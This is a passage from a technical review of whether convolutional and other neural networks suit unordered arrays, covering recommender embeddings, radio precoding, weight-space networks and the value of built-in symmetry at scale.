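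However, both an LSTM and CICYMiner depend on the order of the lines. Neither Dao nor Erbin and colleagues report a test on shuffled matrices, so we don't know how much the stored order contributes for the larger catalogue.

In their review, Erbin and Finotello also tested whether the networks had learned a general rule. They trained CICYMiner on the three-dimensional manifolds with h¹¹ up to 5 and tested it beyond that range. It predicted h¹¹ correctly in 4% of cases, whereas counting rows would have been right more than half the time. Manifolds with a small h¹¹ mostly have matrices with few rows, so the lower part of the padded matrix is blank in nearly all the training examples, and the weights for those positions get almost no training. When the training data included h¹¹ up to 8, accuracy rose to 81%.

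In another family of Calabi–Yau manifolds, each manifold corresponds to a polytope, a four-dimensional solid with flat sides. The input matrix lists the coordinates of the polytope's corners, and reordering the corners or the coordinate axes leaves the Hodge numbers unchanged. Jejjala and Mayorga Peña report that models that respect this symmetry did better on about 78,000 polytopes with 26 corners each, and the best scored close to 97%. They also observe that apparent gains in this field often come from choosing a representation that respects the symmetries.

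How the manifolds are represented can matter more than the network. A later version of the three-dimensional catalogue describes the same manifolds with different equations, chosen so that 99.1% of the matrices are favourable. On that version, Erbin and Finotello's 2021 study reached almost 100% accuracy for h¹¹ with linear regression, using 30% of the data.

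## What do comparisons show for embeddings, wireless channels and neural-network weights?

Filters that spanned whole rows and columns did best on Calabi–Yau matrices, and small square filters did worse. Researchers in three other fields first used ordinary convolutions on arrays without a natural order, and later work compared them with alternatives. These arrays are products of learned vectors in recommender systems, matrices of signal strengths in radio networks, and weights of trained neural networks.

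### Recommender systems

Many recommender systems describe each user and each item, such as a film, by a list of K numbers learned from past choices. Such a list is an *embedding*. In matrix factorisation, the standard method of this type, the predicted interest of a user with embedding p in an item with embedding q is the dot product

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_K q_K.

In 2018 and 2019, three papers added a convolutional network to this kind of model. The network receives the *outer product* of the two embeddings, a K×K matrix with pₓq_y in row x and column y. The diagonal contains the K products summed in the dot product, and every other entry is a product of two different coordinates. Two of the models, ConvNCF and CFM, start from pretrained embeddings, and the third, CoupledCF, trains them together with the network. The papers treated the matrix as an image and credited their gains in accuracy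 to the network's ability to find correlations between coordinates.

The order of an embedding's coordinates is arbitrary. For example, the user embedding (2, 1, 0) and the item embedding (1, 3, 1) have a dot product of 5, and their outer product has the rows (2, 6, 2), (1, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Swapping the second and third coordinates in every embedding changes the user to (2, 0, 1) and the item to (1, 1, 3). The dot product is still 5, but the rows of the outer product become (2, 2, 6), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 3). The entries 2, 6, 1 and 3, which were in one 2×2 window, are now in the four corners.

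Such a swap changes no prediction, so training does not favor any order, and the random starting values determine which one results. A few methods are exceptions, such as PureSVD, which sorts the coordinates by importance. After training, the order is the same for all users and items, so both axes of the outer product have a fixed but arbitrary order, like the columns of a table.

Ferrari Dacrema, Parroni and colleagues (2020), in *Critically Examining the Claimed Value of Convolutions over User-Item Embedding Maps*, tested the three models with the original code and data. In each test, the model ranks items for a user, including one that the user chose but that was left out of the training data. The score, NDCG, is 1 if that item comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it is not in the top ten.

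Researchers put the coordinates of pre-trained embeddings into 20 random orders and trained a new convolutional network for each order. On Yelp reviews, ConvNCF averaged 0.1623, with a standard deviation of 0.0008, compared with 0.1576 for the plain dot product. On Last.fm music data, CFM averaged 0.173, compared with 0.123 for the simpler model it builds on.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues conclude that the order has no relevant effect and describe the variation as almost zero. The variation was almost zero for ConvNCF, but CFM's standard deviation was 0.040, nearly a quarter of its average. They did not report repeated runs with the same order, so this variation could come from the order or from unstable training. The test also compares arbitrary orders only with each other, so it doesn't rule out that a network benefits from whichever coordinates happen to be adjacent.

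To address that possibility, they trained each model again on the diagonal alone, with all other entries set to zero, and on the off-diagonal entries alone.

| Model | Whole matrix | Diagonal only | All but the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNCF | 0.162 | 0.163 | 0.152 |
| CFM | 0.173 | 0.181 | 0.001 |
| CoupledCF | 0.527 | 0.576 | 0.550 |

(CoupledCF's scores are higher partly because the missing item competes with only 99 others, chosen at random.)

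Without the products of different coordinates, ConvNCF and CFM did as well as before and CoupledCF did significantly better. These products contain some information, since ConvNCF scored almost as well with them alone, but they add nothing useful to what the diagonal provides. The trained ConvNCF and CFM models made almost no use of them. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues trained the two models on the whole matrix and set the off-diagonal entries to zero only for the test, ConvNCF's score went from 0.1623 to 0.1622 and CFM's stayed at 0.1730. The convolutional network was acting as a nonlinear function of the K products on the diagonal, which does not require neighbouring entries.

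The gains reported in the original papers also depended on comparison with weak competitors. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 50 settings for each of several older methods that use no neural network. The table shows two of these methods, item-based nearest neighbours, which recommends items similar to the user's earlier choices, and SLIM, which learns the similarities between items by linear regression.

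| Data | Convolutional model | Nearest neighbours | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.161 (ConvNCF) | 0.206 | 0.190 |
| Last.fm | 0.184 (CFM) | 0.469 | 0.527 |
| MovieLens films | 0.578 (CoupledCF) | 0.549 | 0.601 |

Only CoupledCF was competitive, and SLIM still outperformed it. Training the convolutional models took 8 to 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues do not rule out convolution on embeddings. They leave open whether someone could arrange the coordinates to put related ones next to each other, which is the same problem as rearranging the columns of a table.

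### Knowledge graphs

Convolution over embeddings has done better on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). The task is to rank every entity in the graph as a candidate for a missing third element. ConvE, introduced in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2018), reshapes the embeddings of "Paris" and "capital of" into one small matrix each, stacks one on top of the other and applies 3×3 filters. A fully connected layer then turns the feature maps into a vector, and each candidate's score is the dot product of this vector with the candidate's embedding.

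The folding is as arbitrary as the order of the coordinates in a recommender system. Dettmers and colleagues folded the embeddings because a two-dimensional filter combines more coordinates of one embedding with coordinates of the other than a one-dimensional filter does, which does not depend on neighbouring coordinates being related.

Vashishth, Sanyal and colleagues (2020) built InteractE to increase the number of these contacts. The model puts the coordinates into several random orders, arranges the two embeddings like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and wraps the filters round at the edges. The chessboard layout alone can increase the contacts tenfold. Suppose each embedding has 200 numbers and fills a 10×20 matrix, so the stack measures 20×20. Without wrapping, a 3×3 filter fits in 324 positions. In the stacked layout, only 36 of them straddle the seam between the embeddings,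 and each of those contains 18 pairs of numbers from different embeddings, for a total of 648. On the chessboard, every position contains 20 such pairs, for a total of 6,480.

InteractE's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer) was 9%, 7.5% and 23% higher than ConvE's on three standard benchmarks. The gain can't come from a meaningful order, because InteractE shuffles the coordinates at random. The filters are useful here because they mix two vectors with few weights.

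This may also explain why the recommender models gained so little, since the diagonal of their outer product already contained everything the dot product needs. ConvE starts without such products, so its filters and the fully connected layer after them must combine the entity with the relation. Learning the embeddings and filters together may also help, because training can then put values that suit the filters in neighbouring coordinates. But joint learning isn't sufficient by itself, because CoupledCF also learns its embeddings and did better without the off-diagonal products. Comparing ConvE with InteractE can't show whether convolution mixes the vectors better than a method without filters.

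### Radio signals to many phones

A mobile base station with several antennas can send different data to several phones at once. The *channel matrix* H has a row for each phone and a column for each antenna, and each entry is a complex number that describes how the signal from that antenna arrives at that phone. The station has to choose a second matrix V of the same shape, the *precoder*, which sets how much of each phone's signal each antenna transmits, and with what timing. With a good precoder, the signals for a phone reinforce each other there and largely cancel out at the other phones. A common goal is to maximise the total data rate,

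Σₖ log₂(1 + Sₖ / (σ² + Iₖ)),

where Sₖ is the power with which phone k receives its own signal, Iₖ is the power it receives from signals for other phones, and σ² is the noise.

Renumbering the phones or the antennas doesn't change the physical situation, so it only reorders the rows and columns of the best precoder. *Gradient-Driven Graph Neural Networks for Learning Digital and Hybrid Precoder* (2025) expresses this with an equation equivalent to f(PHQ) = P f(H) Q, the same symmetry as for a matrix of ratings. Other radio problems have different symmetries. *Multidimensional Graph Neural Networks for Wireless Communications* (2022) contrasts precoding with separate transmitters that each serve their own receiver, where rows and columns have to be reordered in the same way, as in an adjacency matrix. With several cells, the antennas and users of the same cell have to move together.

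Many earlier studies nevertheless treated the channel matrix as an image. Zhao, Guo and Yang (2022), in *Understanding the Performance of Learning Precoding Policy with GNN and CNNs*, compared five designs on the same task:

- a fully connected network
- a convolutional network with zero padding
- the usual design in earlier studies, which adds fully connected layers on top of the convolutions
- a convolutional network whose filters wrap round at the edges
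- a graph network with the correct symmetry, in which each phone and each antenna is a node and each entry of H belongs to the link between them

Each layer of the graph network computes an entry's new value from its old value, the sum of its row and the sum of its column. Each of these three terms has one weight per pair of input and output channels. The layer that Hartford and colleagues derived for ratings matrices uses the same three terms plus the sum of the whole matrix, which becomes available to the graph network after two layers.

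All the convolutional filters were 3×3, and each network trained on 200,000 random channels. Training maximised the total data rate directly, so it needed no correct answers to learn from. In the table, 100% is the rate achieved by WMMSE, a standard algorithm that improves the precoder step by step. The last column gives the number of training examples each network needed to reach 90% with 8 antennas and 4 phones.

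| Network | 8 antennas, 4 phones | 16 antennas, 8 phones | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 94.7% | 55.7% | 73,000 |
| Convolutional, zero padding | 92.8% | 56.3% | 110,000 |
| Convolutional, then fully connected | 94.6% | 57.2% | 65,000 |
| Convolutional, wrapped round | 98.8% | 88.8% | 20,000 |
| Graph | 99.0% | 91.1% | 12,000 |

With 4 phones, the usual design did no better than a fully connected network, and with 8 it did hardly better. The convolutional network with zero padding needed more data than any other network, and still reached only 94.4% with far more training examples. Wrapping the filters around closed almost all of the gap to the graph network.

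The wrapped network does well because it shares a symmetry with the task. Cyclic shifts are permutations, so the best precoder is equivariant to them. The wrapped network has only this part of the full permutation symmetry, and it needed 1.7 times as many examples as the graph network. Zero padding breaks the shift symmetry near the edges, and in a 4×8 matrix a 3×3 window extends past the edge at 20 of the 32 positions.

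Convolution also assumes locality, which is wrong here because every entry of the best precoder depends on the whole channel matrix. The wrapped network had eight layers, which gave it a receptive field of 17×17, too small to cover the matrix for 32 antennas and 4 phones. Its score fell from 99.0% with 16 antennas to 95.9% with 32. With 7×7 filters it reached 99.1%, and the graph network reached 99.2%. The fully connected network scored 92.0% on its training channels but only 58.3% on new channels of this size.

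Zhao and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the error. These suggest that a fully connected network needs on the order of (KN)² times as many examples as the graph network, for K phones and N antennas. With 4 phones and 8 antennas, (KN)² is 1,024, but the measured ratio is about 6. Like the bounds of Sverdlov and colleagues, these are useful only for ranking the networks.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues gave the antennas a meaningful order by simulating a strong correlation between the channels of neighbouring antennas, which can occur when antennas stand in a line. The zero-padded convolutional network then beat the fully connected one by 86.7% to 78.1%, whereas without the correlation it had been about 2 points behind. The similarity between neighbours may explain this gain. But the graph network, which ignores the order, reached 97.8%, and the wrapped convolutional network reached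 97.6%.

### Interference between pairs

When several transmitters send on the same frequency, each to its own receiver, every transmitter interferes with the other receivers. The task is to set each transmitter's power to maximize the total data rate. The channel matrix has a row and a column for each transmitter-receiver pair, so renumbering the pairs reorders the rows and columns together.

*Graph Neural Networks for Scalable Radio Resource Management* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compares a message-passing network with PCNet, a fully connected network designed for this problem. The message-passing network treats each pair as a node and each interference link between pairs as an edge. It was trained on 10,000 examples, and PCNet on 10 million. The figures are again percentages of the rate that WMMSE achieves, here at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels.

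| Pairs | Message passing | PCNet | Strongest links only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 103.1% | 101.8% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 103.4% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| 50 | 102.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

Scores can exceed 100% because WMMSE does not always find the best solution. With 50 pairs, the best of 100 WMMSE runs reached 104.7%. The last column shows a simple rule that ignores interference and switches on a fixed share of the transmitters, those with the best connection to their own receiver. With 50 pairs, PCNet did slightly worse than this rule, despite having a thousand times as many examples as the message-passing network. Shen and colleagues expect convolutional networks to need about as much data as PCNet, because neither has the symmetry built in, but they did not test a convolutional network.

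A message-passing network trained on small problems can also run on large ones. Shen and colleagues trained theirs with 50 pairs in a square kilometre. It reached 98.9% of WMMSE's rate with 1,000 pairs at roughly the same density in a larger area, and 95.3% with 500 pairs in the original square kilometre. A fully connected network cannot run on a larger problem because its first layer has a fixed number of inputs.

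Eisen and Ribeiro (2019), in *Optimal Wireless Resource Allocation with Random Edge Graph Neural Networks*, reached a similar design by generalising convolution. Their filter takes a list z, with one number per pair, and computes

y = α₀z + α₁Hz + α₂H²z + …,

where the α's are the learned weights. If H is the adjacency matrix of a ring, multiplying by H shifts z by one place, so y is an ordinary circular convolution with the α's as its filter. If H is the channel matrix, multiplying by H instead combines each pair's number with those of the pairs that interfere with it, in proportion to the strength of the interference. Reordering the pairs turns H into PHPᵀ and z into Pz. Since PᵀP = I, (PHPᵀ)ᵏPz equals PHᵏz, so the output is reordered in the same way.

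Their network has 40 weights, five in each of eight layers. With 20 pairs it matched a fully connected network with about 4,000 weights, although it took more training steps, and both beat WMMSE. With 50 pairs its total rate was 3.0, compared with 1.8 for WMMSE. The network trained on 50 pairs also beat WMMSE on wireless networks of up to 500 pairs with the same density, but it fell behind WMMSE on denser ones.

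The studies agree that a built-in symmetry lets a network handle a new order or number of items, but not necessarily a change in the statistics of the data. For example, packing more pairs into the same area produces stronger interference than the network was trained on. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues trained on 6 to 8 phones and tested on 2 to 12, both the wrapped convolutional network and the graph network got clearly worse far from the training range. The convolutional network degraded more because its receptive field has a fixed size. Training on 6 to 8 antennas and testing on 4 to 14 did little harm to either.

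The symmetry can also be too strong, as Eisen and Ribeiro point out, because a network that treats all users alike cannot favour those with priority. Shen and colleagues solve this by giving each node its user's priority as an input. Renumbering the pairs then moves each priority with its user, so the symmetry is correct again.

Zhao and Yang (2022), in *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Radio Resource Allocation*, later built these symmetries into a system that learns to solve more complicated radio problems by trial and error. It reached the same performance as versions that read the state as a matrix, but converged much faster and used much less memory.

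### The weights of a neural network as input

Some researchers train networks whose inputs are the weights of other networks, for instance to predict a network's accuracy without running it. The hidden units of a network have no natural order, so its weight matrices have exchangeable axes.

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, changes the order of a network's weights but not its output. For example, a network has two inputs, two hidden units that replace negative values with zero, and one output. The hidden units have input weights (1, 2) and (3, −1), and the output unit multiplies their values by 4 and 5 and adds the results. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units give 3 and 2, so the output is 4·3 + 5·2 = 22. After the swap, the input weights are (3, −1) and (1, 2), the output weights are 5 and 4, and the output is 5·2 + 4·3 = 22. The outputs also match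 for every other input, but as flat lists the two sets of weights are 1, 2, 3, −1, 4, 5 and 3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 4.

Both matrices have to change together. If we swap only the output weights, the result is 5·3 + 4·2 = 23, so the network computes a different function. In general, reordering a hidden layer by a permutation matrix P changes the weight matrix before it from W₁ to PW₁ and the one after it from W₂ to W₂Pᵀ. A network with three hidden layers of 16 units has (16!)³, or about 9 × 10³⁹, equivalent orderings of its hidden units. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) traces the observation back to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen.

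Two groups published large studies of weights as data in 2020. Eilertsen and colleagues applied one-dimensional convolutions to the flattened weights to infer details of a network's training, such as the data set. This is partly reasonable. In the flat list 1, 2, 3, −1, each hidden unit's two weights are adjacent, so a filter of width two that moves two places at a time would treat every hidden unit the same way. Wider filters combine neighbouring hidden units, whose order is arbitrary.

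Unterthiner and colleagues, in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, found that a few statistics of each layer, such as the mean and variance of its weights, were enough to predict accuracy very well. Reordering the hidden units does not change these statistics, so a predictor that uses them is invariant to the reordering. But the statistics leave out how the layers fit together. For example, the networks that output 22 and 23 above have identical statistics in every layer, so the predictor cannot distinguish them.

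### Networks that respect the order of hidden units

In 2023 the groups of Navon and Zhou independently built networks that take another network's individual weights as input and are equivariant to reorderings of its hidden units. Their layers extend the layer used for ratings matrices. Because neighbouring weight matrices share a hidden layer, the output for each weight also depends on sums over the neighbouring matrices.

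Navon and colleagues tested their equivariant network on the weights of small networks, each trained to reproduce one picture of a handwritten digit. The task was to identify the digit from the weights. The equivariant network got about 86% right, compared with about 18% for a fully connected network given the flattened weights and 10% for guessing.

A common benchmark is the Small CNN Zoo, which contains thousands of small convolutional networks trained with different settings. The task is to rank the networks by their accuracy on test images, using their weights. The usual score is Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, which runs from −1 to 1. The standard baseline is STATNN, which uses the statistics of Unterthiner and colleagues.

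*Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) reports that networks that read raw weights beat STATNN on both of its image sets, greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The test networks had been trained with settings that did not occur in the training data. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) trained a permutation-invariant predictor on the raw weights of 8,000 recurrent networks, and it ranked the remaining networks by success rate significantly better than STATNN did.

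*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou et al., 2023) also compared two degrees of symmetry. One version respects only reorderings of the hidden units. The other also treats the inputs and outputs of the analysed network as exchangeable, which is wrong for a classifier because each output stands for a particular class. The version with less symmetry had about 1.4 times as many parameters and predicted the classifiers' accuracy significantly better. The inputs and outputs have the same order in every example, and the predicting network must distinguish them.

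### Symmetries other than order

Rescaling a hidden unit's weights, like reordering the units, can leave the function unchanged. In the small example, multiplying the first hidden unit's input weights by 10 gives (10, 20), and dividing its output weight by 10 gives 0.4. For the input (1, 1), this unit still contributes 0.4 · 30 = 12. Any positive factor works for units that replace negative values with zero. For tanh units, flipping the signs of the input and output weights together also leaves the function unchanged.

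A network that respects only reorderings treats these versions as different inputs. *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) tested this on the Small CNN Zoo by randomly reordering and rescaling the hidden units. The more strongly the weights were rescaled, the more the scores of STATNN and the permutation-equivariant networks dropped. The paper's own network has the rescaling symmetry built in. *Equivariant Polynomial Functional Networks* (2024) added products of weights from different layers and did better still, on both the original and the rescaled weights. Its advantage on the original weights shows that a network must be able to compute the right function as well as respect the symmetry. The part of the Zoo with this type of unit is fairly small, with 6,050 networks for training and 1,513 for testing, according to *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026).

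A layer designed for the weights of one architecture does not fit another, so some methods turn the analysed network into a graph, which lets one model process many architectures. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) describes two from 2024, Graph Metanetworks and Neural Graphs. Message passing automatically respects reordering of the hidden units, as it does for the nodes of any graph. Transformers have other symmetries, and *Interfaces and Modules* cites layers that respect reordering of the attention heads and continuous changes to the matrices that compute attention scores.

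Another way to avoid the problem is to run the analysed network on a few chosen inputs, called probes, and use its responses. All equivalent versions of a network give the same responses, so the order of the hidden units does not affect them. *Finite Probes Suffice* lists several studies that combine such responses with the weights.

Designers can write down the whole symmetry of a graph or ratings matrix before choosing a network, but this is harder for weights. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) describes the number of symmetries as an open question and raises the possibility that symmetries in the training data affect it. It proposes a method for learning symmetries from a given network, which designers could then build into the networks that read its weights.

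## Does the mismatch matter when models and datasets are large?

Many comparisons between convolutional networks and their alternatives use small networks and at most a few hundred thousand examples. Some researchers argue that a large enough model can learn the structure of its data from examples, so designers no longer need to build it in.

### The no-free-lunch theorem and a reply

People who match architectures to data often cite a *no-free-lunch theorem* that David Wolpert proved in 1996. If we average over every possible labelling of the inputs, all learners classify unseen examples equally well, and with two classes their accuracy is 50%. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of all inputs but one. For every labelling in which the last label is 1, another has the same training labels but a last label of 0. If all labellings are equally likely, the training labels contain no information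 about the last one. By this measure, a convolutional network and a decision tree perform equally well on a medical table, and neither does better than random guessing.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) object that almost all the labellings in this average have no pattern. They measure pattern by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. At most one in 524,288 strings of a given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string, so the theorem is mostly about data that nobody could compress or learn.

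Real labels can be compressed, because any classifier that predicts them can also be used to encode them in fewer bits. Writing down 10,000 yes-or-no labels takes 10,000 bits. With a classifier that gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, it takes about 1,520 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. Goldblum and colleagues used small fully connected networks to compress the labels of most of the tables they tried.

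They argue that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns, even before training. GPT-2 language models with random weights generate repetitive sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1 far more often than irregular ones. If real data and networks share this bias, one flexible type of network could handle many kinds of data, including some its designers never considered.

### Table columns as pixels

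Goldblum and colleagues tested this on tables, whose structure is mismatched to convolution. They turned each row of a table into a one-channel image, with one pixel per feature and zeros in the unused pixels, and trained a small nine-layer convolutional network to predict the row's class. The tables covered subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. They discarded examples until all classes were equally common, so that a network could not score well by always predicting the most common class.

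They then calculated an upper limit on the network's error on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

where R(h) is the true error of the trained network h, R̂(h) is its training error, n is the number of training examples and K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained description of h. Few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data by luck. Nobody can compute K(h) exactly, but any compressed copy of the network gives an upper limit. To keep the copies small, Goldblum and colleagues trained the weights only along 250 to 2,000 random directions, the technique that Li, Farkhoor and colleagues applied to shuffled digits, and then rounded the result.

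If a network compresses to 8,000 bits and is trained on 60,000 examples, its true error is at most 21.5 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. With 600,000 examples, the margin falls to 6.8 points. On the tabular datasets in the experiment, this upper limit on the error came close to the measured test error. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple functions accounts for almost all of the network's success on data with no spatial structure.

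This is good evidence that convolutional networks learn something real from tables. It doesn't show whether they are a sensible choice, because the bound only limits how far a network's error on new rows can exceed its training error. A network that misclassifies 30% of its training rows and 31% of new rows generalises almost perfectly, but a tree ensemble that misclassifies 20% of new rows is much better. Goldblum and colleagues do not report the errors of fully connected networks or trees on these tables, and they use fully connected networks only to compress labels. A preference for simplicity that all networks share also can't explain why one does better than another.

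Another experiment in the same paper compares architectures directly. GoogLeNet is a fairly small convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer. The third row is for a combination of their outputs, with a penalty on the weight given to ViT.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Both, with a preference for GoogLeNet | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

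Goldblum and colleagues present the third row as a single learner that works at every scale, so nobody has to choose a network by hand. That is fair, although it scored 3 points below GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100. But the combined learner does well on the small datasets because it contains a convolutional network. A suitable architecture made a difference of more than 20 points with CIFAR's 50,000 training images, and the more flexible network did better only on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million.

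They also argue that data can be used to choose the architecture. By the same type of bound, if someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, its true error will be within 2.4 points of its held-out error with 99% probability. (The paper gives 3.4 points.) Comparing several designs therefore requires little data, but it only helps if one of them is good. For a graph, comparing a convolutional network with a fully connected one only identifies the better of two networks that lack the symmetry.

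### Symmetry that networks learn from images

Large transformers are the best-known case of a network succeeding without the convolutional assumptions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced ViT, which performed very well against the best convolutional networks after pre-training on large amounts of data. Nguyen and colleagues got strong results with single-pixel tokens in supervised learning, reconstruction of hidden parts of images, and image generation. Single-pixel tokens require much more computation, because a 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, so each attention layer computes 65,536 times as many scores.

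Such networks may have learned the symmetry that convolution builds in. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured this by moving an image very slightly and recording how fast the output changes:

Lf(x) = d/dt f(Tₜx) at t = 0,

where Tₜ shifts the image by t pixels. If a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes a class score from 2.00 to 2.03, the derivative is about 0.3. Gruver and colleagues squared this number, averaged it over the outputs and over many images, and called the result the *local equivariance error*. It is zero for a perfectly invariant classifier.

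"The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance" reports the translation equivariance error of 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate classifiers had lower equivariance error, and at equal accuracy convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than transformers or Mixers. Using a larger model, more data or a better training procedure often reduced the error more than adding a filter designed to prevent aliasing. Much of the remaining error came from aliasing, which affects every architecture because ordinary nonlinear functions also cause it.

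A transformer can learn to handle rotations too. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned one that had been pre-trained on photographs, using handwritten digits rotated by random angles. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, fewer than most networks with built-in rotation symmetry, whose error rates ranged from 0.68% to 2.28%.

All of this evidence comes from data-rich settings and from symmetries of images. The learned symmetry also became less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. For both convolutional networks and transformers, the equivariance error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images. The measure does not apply to reorderings, because reordering a list has no equivalent of shifting an image by a hundredth of a pixel.

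### What built-in symmetry is worth at scale

Two studies have measured how the benefit of building in a symmetry changes as training computation grows. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) simulated 400,000 scenes in which 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. Given two moments in a scene, a network had to predict where every object would be at the next. The laws of motion stay the same when a scene is moved or rotated, and the study compared a standard transformer with one that has this symmetry built in. Training used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

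The best test loss for a budget of C operations followed a power law for both networks:

- standard transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

By these formulas, the standard network's loss is 2.3 times as high as the equivariant network's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times as high at the largest. The difference between the exponents is within the statistical uncertainty, so the data are consistent with a constant advantage of about a factor of two for the equivariant network. This comparison is at equal operation counts. Training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently.

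Brehmer and colleagues also varied the amount of data at a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations. With little data, the standard transformer fell far behind the equivariant network. It caught up when they trained it for thousands of passes with augmentation, randomly moving, turning or mirroring each scene every time. Their smallest training set was equivalent to about 370 snapshots, so augmentation can replace a built-in symmetry even when data are scarce. When there was enough data to show each scene only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead.

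Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with scale. They trained networks on 34 million molecules to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The loss again follows a power law, and a higher exponent means that extra computation reduces the loss more.

| Network | Treatment of rotations | Exponent for computation | Loss reduction from ten times the computation |
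|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | none built in | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | more detailed geometric quantities | 0.40 | 60% |

The ranking was the same when they measured training time on identical hardware. They also tried to teach the plain network the symmetry by adding a penalty calculated on five rotated copies of each molecule. Training then took six times as much computation, and the exponent didn't change. Augmentation didn't change the exponent either. With 1% of the data and 100 passes, augmentation kept the plain network from overfitting, but eSEN's lead over it grew as computation increased.

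However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. The last three networks all respect rotations, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, a much wider gap than the one between the plain network and EGNN. The amount of geometric detail a layer can represent seems to matter at least as much as symmetry. This could also explain why Brehmer and colleagues found a smaller effect, since they made their two transformers as alike as they could.

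Neither study removed permutation symmetry, the symmetry relevant to arrays without a natural order. Brehmer and colleagues treat the parts of a scene as an unordered set and give them no position labels, so both of their transformers are equivariant to permutations. They point out that even their baseline has inductive biases. All four of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks pass messages between atoms, so they do not depend on how the atoms are numbered. The debate about whether networks can learn symmetry at scale is thus largely about rotations and shifts, among networks that already have permutation symmetry.

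### Why reorderings are harder to learn than shifts

Augmentation easily covers the shifts of an image. Moving a picture by up to 8 pixels in each direction gives 289 versions, and training can include them all in a few hundred passes. Neighbouring versions look alike, so a network that handles shifts of 3 and 5 pixels will probably handle 4. Three-dimensional rotations form a larger group, but every rotation is close to one of about 15,000 orientations spaced 10 degrees apart.

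A set of 20 items has so many possible orders that a computer processing a billion per second would need 77 years to go through them once. Larger models don't reduce this number, and most of the orders bear little resemblance to each other as lists.

A network might learn to ignore order after seeing a small sample of the possible orders, so the number of orders doesn't prove that it can't learn the symmetry. The rule is very simple in Goldblum and colleagues' sense, since a short program can ignore order by adding up a list. But training has to find the rule within a particular architecture. In a fully connected network, this requires thousands of separate weights to become equal, and nothing in the design pushes them to do so. The available results are discouraging. Random reordering didn't help the fully connected network of Dym and colleagues to recognise digits stored as points, and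 PCNet did poorly on 50 interfering radio pairs even after ten million training examples.

### Foundation models for tables

Transformers have recently come close to learning one permutation symmetry, that of the columns of a table. A network that trains on a single table doesn't need it, because the column order is fixed. A *tabular foundation model* trains on a huge number of tables and then makes predictions for new ones. The third column may be blood pressure in one table and the price of a flight in the next, so the columns are exchangeable. The rows are exchangeable as well.

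The most prominent example is version 2 of TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. It can fill in missing labels in a new table in a single pass, without further training. The network keeps a vector for each cell, or in the default version for each pair of cells in a row. In each layer, cells exchange information first within rows and then within columns, with the same weights for all rows and all columns.

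On 29 classification tables with at most 10,000 rows, TabPFN scored 0.939 on a scale where 1 is the best result on each table and 0 the worst. CatBoost, the strongest tree ensemble, scored 0.752 with default settings and 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. Tables this small are typical. On OpenML, a public collection, 76% of datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows, so for most tables, a model can get plentiful data only by learning from other tables.

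Hollmann and colleagues' network isn't quite invariant to the order of columns, although they write that their design makes it invariant to the order of both rows and columns. It adds a random label to every column to distinguish columns with the same statistics, and because it pairs neighbouring columns, the result depends on which columns are neighbours.

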